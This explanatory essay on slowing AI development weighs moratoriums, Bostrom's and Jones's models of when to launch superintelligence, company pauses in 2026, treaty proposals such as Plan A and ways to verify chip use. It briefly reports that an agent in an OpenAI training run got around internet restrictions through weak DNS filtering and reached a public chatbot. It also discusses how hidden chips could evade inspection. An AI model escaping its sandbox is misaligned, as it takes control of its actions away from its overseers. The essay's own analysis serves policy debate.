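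The stronger part of the reply is that data centers bring in tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, gets nearly half its property tax revenue from them, and the county estimates that they pay $26 for every dollar of services they use. That money pays for schools, so banning data centers there would take resources away from social needs, at least locally.

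Few places do as well as Loudoun. The auditors found that data centers' share of local revenue in five Virginia communities ranged from less than 1% to 31%, and that the state's sales tax exemption for the industry cost $928 million in fiscal 2023. Towns and states compete for these projects by offering subsidies, which cancel part of the benefit. The moratorium bill's ban on subsidies would end this competition. The ban may be the bill's most useful provision for public budgets, and Congress could try to pass it separately. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would stop asking for local property tax breaks on its data centers and would pay enough for electricity to keep households' bills from rising. If companies kept such promises, they would address some of the voters' main complaints without building any less.

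### What a construction moratorium would do to AI

A national moratorium would slow AI by an uncertain amount, because companies could still find better methods and train larger models on the chips they have. The ban on upgrades matters almost as much as the ban on new buildings, because companies could otherwise replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so officials or courts would have to decide whether replacing a broken server with a better one counts.

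A company could also keep making its training runs larger for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research. Sanders's separate bill on superintelligence addresses dangerous capabilities more directly. Local measures would slow AI even less than a national moratorium, since developers can usually build in another county.

A moratorium would more quickly affect who can use AI. Demand would keep growing while the number of chips stayed the same, so companies would probably raise prices or ration access. An advertising agency might then outbid a public hospital for computing time, unless the government reserved some for the hospital.

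## The objection that restraint delays benefits

One objection to restraint is that slowing AI also delays its benefits, which may include saving lives. If so, some people would die because of the delay, though nobody could identify them.

### The people who die in the meantime

The journalist Kelsey Piper set out the objection in *The Costs of Caution* (2023), although she favors going slower. About 150,000 people die every day, and she argues that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that could do their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of millions more. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

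Piper was answering Josh Cason, a Twitter user who had asked people with terminally ill loved ones whether they had time to wait for a "make believe moratorium." Her own grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted a slowdown, because the world could not recover from the worst kind of catastrophe.

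The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, drew the opposite conclusion. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) holds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder." He could be so certain because he gave the danger of AI almost no weight. In another essay that year, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error." Someone who accepts even a small risk of catastrophe would also have to count the deaths AI could cause.

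The Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for the people whom faster progress might have saved. In it, Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, says the argument against slowing AI is so powerful because, if AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die. He then questions whether AI can cure cancer.

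Some of these deaths also have little to do with missing knowledge. Piper mentions the five million families a year who bury a child under five. Doctors already know how to prevent or treat the causes of more than half of those deaths, but the families lack vaccines, clean water or a clinic. Superintelligence might make these cheaper, but more funding would also help families get them.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

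A simple case shows how much a delay must improve safety to be justified. Suppose that a successful launch of superintelligence would immediately end all deaths, that a failed one would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Let P be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today and P′ the risk if it happens in a year.

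With a launch today, the share of living people who can expect to survive is 1 − P. With a launch in a year, it is 0.9925 × (1 − P′), because 0.75% will have died while waiting. Waiting is better when

P − P′ > 0.0075 × (1 − P′)

The delay must therefore cut the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points times the chance of success. If the risk today is 20%, the cut must be at least about 0.6 points, which would save about 50 million lives on average. A launch today would save about as many on average during the year, since it would have an 80% chance of preventing 62 million deaths.

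| Risk of catastrophe today | Cut needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk that safety work must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

People with the same values can therefore disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently. To support a pause, someone who puts the risk at 1% would need safety researchers to remove three quarters of it in a year, which seems a lot to ask. Someone who puts it at 20% would need them to remove only a thirtieth.

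### Slower cures, better tools and wasted years

Cures would take time to develop and test after a successful launch. If they took 15 years, that alone would barely change the number of deaths caused by a delay. Delaying the launch by a year would still push the cures back a year, and the victims would be the people who died in the last year of waiting.

The long time cures take to develop weakens the objection much more if something other than AI is the cause. Researchers could use the year of delay to collect patient data and run trials that they would have needed anyway. If delaying AI by a year postponed cures by only four months, the 0.75 in the calculation would fall to 0.25.

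The result also depends on how many years of life a cure adds. Most people who die in a given year are old. If a cure gave them ten more years on average, while a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, people would lose far fewer years of life to the delay than in the simple case, and the 0.75 would fall below 0.2.

Narrow tools could also save some people during the wait. If they prevented a third of the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, the 0.75 would fall to 0.5. A third is optimistic for a single year, and a more plausible tenth would leave the figure at almost 0.7.

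If the extra year doesn't improve safety, the delay causes deaths without any benefit. It could even increase the danger if chips and methods kept improving during a pause and capabilities then jumped when it ended. But a pause that does little to slow AI also causes fewer deaths. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and it presumably delays cures by about the same amount.

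The calculation also leaves out every harm short of human extinction. An article in the magazine The Argument expresses less fear of extinction than Piper does, but it warns that AI could destabilize labor markets and schools. Extra time to adapt to those changes has some value even if it doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out a much fuller version of this calculation. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient, who stands for humanity, may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and has to decide whether to have the operation and how long to wait for a better surgeon.

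Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

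Those limits apply to a choice between now and never, which few supporters of restraint propose. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited length, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. His second model is more useful because it allows waiting. It assumes that safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. The best time to wait is

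t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching immediately.

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
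| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A short wait before launch makes sense both when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the best wait before launch from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. It rises to 1.1 years once the model also accounts for people valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. The launch would then carry a 17.9% chance of killing everyone.

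Bostrom's last models let the speed of safety work vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work then removes risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year before slowing down. With a 20% starting risk, the best pause lasts about nine months. If developers could also choose when to reach AGI, the best plan in the model would be to reach it sooner and launch 3.7 years earlier than the default date. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." It favors a short pause near the end of development over a long one now, so supporters of an immediate pause have to argue that development is already near its end or that later governments would fail to act.

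One assumption makes the basic model favor launching too early. To give people an average of 40 years to live, Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 2.5%, the same for everyone in every year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay more than threefold. With 0.75% in his formula, the best wait in the 20% case grows from 8 months to about 11 years, or slightly less after accounting for population aging. The correction matters less in the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life, because impatience for a better life affects that result more than the death rate does. In that version, "launch now" becomes a wait of about two and a half years.

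Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds and most of politics, and he says it doesn't support any particular policy. He finds that giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the best delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that existing people care about more than their own years of life, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a reasonable morality. He adds that people love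 their parents as well as their children, so concern for family is a reason for speed as well as for caution.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom is harsher. He calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent. That label fits the paper's advice about reaching AGI better than its advice about pausing afterward.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom himself reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted people who don't exist yet. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the stars in our part of the universe loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He still puts preventing extinction ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He concludes that reducing the risk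 of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

By that standard, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one part in a billion. For people now alive, the required cut was up to 0.75 percentage points, several million times larger. The 2003 paper already said that someone who cared only about existing people should put more weight on speed, since those people need to survive long enough to benefit.

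Waiting may be more dangerous than the one-in-a-billion figure implies, because humanity could destroy itself by other means in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from superintelligence. The earlier calculation applies if the death rate is replaced with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance were 0.1% and a successful superintelligence would remove it, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points times the chance of success to be worthwhile. This is much more than one in a billion, but far less than 0.75.

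*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* raises a different objection to the 2003 argument. It argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, they could still spread through the universe, so the loss would be a disaster for eight billion people but not an astronomical one. This objection depends on whether the AI systems' existence would have any value. If they had no experiences, a universe full of them might be worth no more than an empty one.

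### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk a society should accept to become richer. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI use therefore adds 10% to consumption, against an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption (1% × 6), so people should keep using it.

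But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to another dollar. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

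If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If AI is twice as dangerous, the expected loss is 12% a year from the start, so they shouldn't use it at all. Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up," so the contrast between these results matters more than any one of them.

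His second model treats extinction as a single risk that people run when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, satisfaction has an upper limit, however much people consume. Even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, because they are exactly what extinction would take away. In the last column, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and a risk of more than one in four becomes acceptable.

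The case for accepting large risks therefore depends much more on AI extending lives than on AI making people rich. By Jones's numbers, someone who doubts the medical promises should accept a risk of a few percent at most, unless the benefit of extra wealth shrinks unusually slowly as people get richer.

Jones's second model also has a limitation that favors AI, because it compares adopting the technology with never adopting it. He acknowledges that waiting may be better while the risk is still falling. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting a programming error in August 2025, found that some pauses are worthwhile. Jones also counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that the acceptable risks would be lower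 if they are right.

### Pierson's choice

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, hoped that GPT-6 would be a disappointment, although she has more reason than most to want faster progress. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026), she writes that she carries a mutation that greatly increases her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, got breast cancer at 45. Pierson, who is 35, had her ovaries removed a few weeks before writing the essay.

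Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI does best where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely, as in chess, but nobody can experiment freely on cancer patients. Most experts in a survey she advised on also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Amodei, who mentored her when she was a student, predicted in 2024 that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%. By 2026 he was calling talk of AI curing cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring," according to Transformer.

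Her other reason is that institutions aren't ready. Within days of Anthropic releasing its Fable 5 model, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and the company then shut it down entirely. Pierson thinks the episode shows that nobody was prepared, though she doesn't say who overreacted. She would wait longer for a cure if that meant a more careful approach.

Pierson's essay is good evidence that a person can understand both the technology and the disease and still prefer delay, but it is weaker evidence about what other patients should want. She had surgery that lowered her risk, and she may have decades to wait. Someone with six months to live is in the position Cason described, and under Bostrom's model would have much more reason to hurry. Pierson can accept the risk of waiting for herself, but a slowdown would impose it on others who might choose differently. Acceleration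 likewise exposes everyone to the danger of AI, whether they agree or not.

If her first reason is right and AI won't cure cancer soon, she gives up little by waiting, so even a small safety gain is worth the delay. Only her second reason would still count against speed if a cure were close.

### Whether medicine could go ahead on its own

Supporters of selective restraint reply that a pause on frontier chatbots would not affect scan readers, protein models or clinical trials. Pierson adds that medicine hasn't made full use of the AI it already has. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyze medical data, but now they describe what they want in plain English, and one recently made a discovery this way. They could continue this work during a pause on new training.

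Their opponents can answer that Pierson's students rely on general models, which exist because companies were free to build them for everyone. Medical researchers use the same chips, programming tools and training methods as the rest of the industry, and revenue from software and advertising helps pay for this technology. If general models stopped improving, medical research would miss out on further gains like those in protein design.

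Even a narrowly aimed precaution can affect medicine. Anthropic feared that people might use Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so it initially blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology. According to Pierson, this made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than weaker models the company had already released. Anthropic said the block was temporary, but in the short run it may have hindered her laboratory more than a general slowdown in capabilities would have.

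The reply is strongest against the version of the objection most people hear, that delay means fewer treatments for familiar diseases. It is weaker against Bostrom's version, because the long lives he envisions depend on stopping aging, and no existing narrow tool is close to doing that. But he agrees that slowing AI would do less harm if medicine advanced without it. He writes that if people could expect age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive to see it.

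### When a temporary limit becomes permanent

A pause could also last much longer than its supporters intend. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who decides to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. A government might likewise postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the date approached, even if each delay was reasonable. Officials are rarely very old or very ill, so each new group might prefer to wait a few more decades.

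In the break-even calculation, people now alive lose more from a 1% chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent than from the year's deaths. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the pause would have to cut the risk by about 1.4 percentage points to break even, instead of the 0.6 needed if it were certain to end. A permanent pause should also worry those who care about future generations, because Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential.

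But "permanent" means different things to these two groups. A 60-year ban would outlast most people now alive, so for them it would be effectively permanent. It would hardly matter over millions of years, provided that humanity survived and the ban did eventually end.

Some restrictions on research and technology have ended within a few years, while others have lasted for decades. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, met the following year to discuss safety, and were working under official guidelines by 1976. In 2014, the US government paused funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. But its 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The biologists had a well-defined safety problem and wanted to get back to work, whereas the flight ban had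 no end date and few voters missed supersonic flights.

Powerful AI companies would press to resume development, which makes an accidental permanent ban in one country less likely. The risk of permanence is more worrying with an international ban. If one country keeps a bad rule, others can show what it is missing, but Bostrom points out that a tightly enforced global regime would leave nowhere for development to continue. He thinks the safest pause in this respect is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. With leads of only a few months, though, such a pause might be too short to achieve much.

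The wording of a law can reduce the danger that a pause lasts too long. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months but set no maximum. The data center moratorium would last until Congress expressly lifted it, so a deadlock in Congress would prolong it. If a pause instead expired unless Congress renewed it, its supporters would have to win a vote to extend it, and a deadlock could end it before the safety work was finished. Which default is better depends on whether one more year of delay or one premature launch would do more harm, and a legislature would have to decide that before it knew how the safety research had gone.

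## The objection that restraint cannot be made to hold

A pause might also end too soon, or never properly begin. People who think restraint is unworkable make four different claims:

1. Companies will not slow down while their competitors keep going.
2. Governments will not agree to limits.
3. Nobody could catch a government or company that cheated.
4. Limits lose their force as technology improves.

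These claims need different answers. A national law could restrain a reluctant company but not a foreign government. Even a treaty that every country signed would be of little use if one of them could run a large project in secret.

### What the companies did in 2026

*What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies might all privately agree that racing ahead without safety guarantees is madness, but none wants to urge caution while the others keep going. In 2026, however, two leading developers stopped or delayed some of their work, though no law required it.

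On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This second pause ended on October 1.

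*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says the agent exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company abandoned that training run and planned a new one. ChatGPT kept working throughout, so the pause probably cost OpenAI little immediate revenue.

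Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had preceded the delay. The company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Its existing models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

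Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate restraint, because it covers only one morning's trading and the same essay proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

These cases disprove the strongest form of the claim, that no company will ever slow down alone. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. He doubts that an industry can police itself when so much money depends on speed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Anthropic's 14-day wait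 before using a new model for AI research amounts to slowing to 85.

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Amodei considers the steps in the Accord similar to his proposal for evaluators inside each company.

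None of these deadlines requires a company to slow down. Auditors who already knew a company's systems could later check whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, but the Accord does not assure companies that a competitor would make the same promise.

### How six weeks become two or three days

Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI development. The model projects the supply of chips and simulates how people and AI systems use them to find better methods. Better methods produce better AI, which speeds up the research. The forecasters add a policy to the simulation and compare the date of a milestone with its date in a run without the policy. They repeat this under a wide range of assumptions and report the median.

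Since research continues during the delay, the company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, a six-week delay would set research back by only 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6% is an illustration, not a figure from the AI Futures Project.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to study Amodei's waiting period and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A waiting period would delay superintelligence by more than a single late training run would, because it applies to every new generation of models. The delay is still modest because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

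Two or three days is a rough estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters all expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a similar model but assumes that AI will improve much more slowly at judging which results matter in practice. That one change moved the predicted arrival of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

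The explanation for the small effect is more reliable than the figure of two or three days. That figure also doesn't measure everything the delay achieves. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model from theft, and a company can make real progress on that in six weeks.

### Whether governments would agree

A country has to keep racing whatever its rival does only if it would rather race than share a safe tie, although writers on AI often describe the race as a trap that leaves each side no choice. Suppose a government values a safe tie 70% as much as a safe victory, and a catastrophe at zero. If it trusts its rival to hold back, it should do the same when it thinks racing carries more than a 30% risk of catastrophe, but it should race if it thinks the risk is 5%. The chance of getting caught would make cheating less attractive in both cases.

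Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that an arms race is a poor comparison if the winner is likely to die along with the loser. But this would restrain leaders only if they believed it, and President Trump's statement that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that he doesn't. In September his administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline would not itself limit AI development, but the two governments would need a channel like it before they could negotiate limits.

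A country could also slow down before it has an agreement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would slow China as well. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation. A slowdown would leave them with weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible for companies that mainly follow others, but less so for those that develop important methods of their own, as DeepSeek has.

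In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports preparing for cooperation now, even if nobody needs to slow down yet. He argues that if governments wait until the danger is obvious, they will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own plan for an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A is a story about the future rather than a draft treaty. In it, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it pays. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the story, explains how it would work:

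1. The United States proposes joint regulation and China accepts. China has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.
2. The two governments take control of new chips. They order the few companies that design and make them, including Nvidia, Huawei, TSMC and SMIC, to supply only licensed customers, and they send inspectors to the factories.
3. They look for the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of them.
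4. Owners move the chips to licensed data centers, which the other country's auditors may inspect. Monitoring equipment lets each side see what the other is doing with its chips.
5. Both countries put the same ceiling on AI's capabilities and raise it at the same rate. Existing companies continue to train and sell models below it.
6. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at about the level of the most brilliant people. AI systems of that level work on alignment inside guarded data centers, and superintelligence follows around 2040 if the work succeeds.

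Plan A warns against going too slowly as well as too fast, mainly because the agreement could fall apart during a long delay. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A long delay would also give a secret project more time, allow cheaper hardware to become dangerous, and leave the world exposed to threats that safe AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

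### What the missing chips could do

If a country owned the equivalent of a million H100 chips and 1.5% went undiscovered, the equivalent of 15,000 would remain hidden. At 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that to train. Plan A is more concerned that a government would use the hidden chips for a military AI that improved itself until it gave its owner a decisive advantage. Plan A calculates that this would take more than a decade.

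That estimate seems to depend heavily on how quickly training methods improve. If training continued to become six times more efficient every year, the 15,000 hidden chips could do after about two years and four months what the full million could do at the start. A small secret team would make such progress slowly by itself, but it could also use research published elsewhere. Plan A includes some easy measures to slow the spread of better methods, but none to stop research into them, because that might require what Astral Codex Ten calls "authoritarian-seeming interventions."

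The difficulty of making restraint hold is probably the plan's most serious weakness. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues includes such restrictions, with the drawback that it limits what scientists may study.

The plan also has a problem with timing. Its monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, while its authors now expect AI to automate AI research in 2027. Governments that wanted to act sooner would have to use cruder methods. Barnett mentions switching the chips off as a last resort and letting inspectors from the rival country confirm it. That would work for a short emergency, but it would also shut down ordinary uses of AI, including hospital chatbots.

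### Checking where chips are and what they compute

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of that computer. *The Closing Window* proposes building location checks into new chips and making the chips stop working without them. The Chip Security Act, which Mowshowitz lists among three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass, would require location checks for exported AI chips. Neither measure would help with chips that smugglers have already moved.

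Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would later give inspectors the training records, and the inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the run and check whether the fingerprints matched. They would not have to watch every calculation to catch a company that disguised a forbidden run as a permitted one. Such methods are still prototypes, and Barnett warns that they would have to withstand attacks by a government.

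Arms control offers both an encouraging and a discouraging precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons program. Western governments learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

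Large training runs are fairly promising targets for detection. The data centers they use are hard to hide, like missile factories, because satellites can photograph them and they need a great deal of electricity. The prospects are very poor for detecting copies of existing models, which are easy to hide, like germs. The parameters of the best freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

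### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still halt AI later if they changed their minds. He does not argue that they should halt it now. He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges that governments could reverse only four of them without great difficulty, while six would be difficult to reverse and five almost impossible.

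| Development | Can governments reverse it? | What Barnett would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to places nobody tracks | With difficulty | Find existing stocks, fight smuggling and put location checks on new chips |
| Many more countries learn to make AI chips | With difficulty | Restrict exports of chipmaking machines |
| Small clusters become enough to train a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Restrict research into more efficient methods |
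| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Make developers report capabilities and incidents before that point |
| Countries refuse inspections | Yes | Begin exchanging information with rivals now |

Limits on AI development would have to cover training a dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. A frontier training run may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, and no one knows how to prove to a rival country that all of them have been deleted. Once such a model existed, governments would therefore have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

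Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early, and he believes the drawbacks of his measures would be relatively small. That is a fair assessment of incident reports and diplomacy. But he also suggests that chip companies sell less to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centers instead. This would make universities and small companies more dependent on a few of the richest firms in the world, a drawback he says little about.

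### Better methods, and the jump after a pause

A fixed compute cap becomes less effective as methods improve, but it may also slow those improvements. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this effect using AI's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks a system can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that would have doubled every six months would double every twelve.

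The paper's main test compares models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rises with training compute at about the same rate in both, although their algorithms differ. This supports one part of the theory, but it doesn't show that researchers would run out of ideas without more chips. Barnett's catalog of important innovations that needed hardly any compute suggests that they wouldn't. Limits on compute still become less effective over time, though probably more slowly than a simple projection of past progress implies.

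Some also worry that AI would leap forward when a pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. A developer might resume at its old rate, so that a one-year pause delayed later progress by a year, or it might quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects the outcome to be somewhere in between.

The result depends on what the pause covers. Suppose a government bans large training runs for a year but lets research and chip production continue. If methods become six times more efficient and a company doubles its chips, its first run after the ban could be equivalent to one 12 times the size of its last. Safety researchers would have had a year to prepare, but no intermediate models to study. A ban that also covered research and new chips would make the jump much smaller.

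annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would avoid the problem by letting training continue. A developer would file a fingerprint of each new version with an auditor and then wait at least 10 days before using it for anything except safety tests. The wait might later grow to 90 days.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for measures that a regulator can adjust, such as a rising cap or a variable tax, because nobody knows beforehand when extra time will be most useful. Plan A's ceiling works this way. If a cap rises gradually, a developer can't use all the chips and ideas accumulated over a year at once, though someone has to keep enforcing the cap when the emergency seems over.

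### Technologies that people held back

Grace's 2022 essay lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or abandoned, often without a treaty. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and some genetic engineering. Another is vaccines against strep A. American regulators kept them out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

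The list refutes the idea that someone will always build whatever is possible and profitable. It is weaker evidence that countries could restrain AI, because the examples differ greatly in how much countries gave up and who could defy the restraint. Countries that gave up nuclear power, for instance, lost a valuable source of electricity, but they could burn coal instead and had no reason to fear a neighbor that kept its reactors.

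The pause on recombinant DNA research is a closer parallel to AI because the researchers themselves asked for it. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they might produce dangerous bacteria. Scientists generally complied. The pause was short, nobody was selling a product yet, and most of the laboratories that could have defied it depended on public grants.

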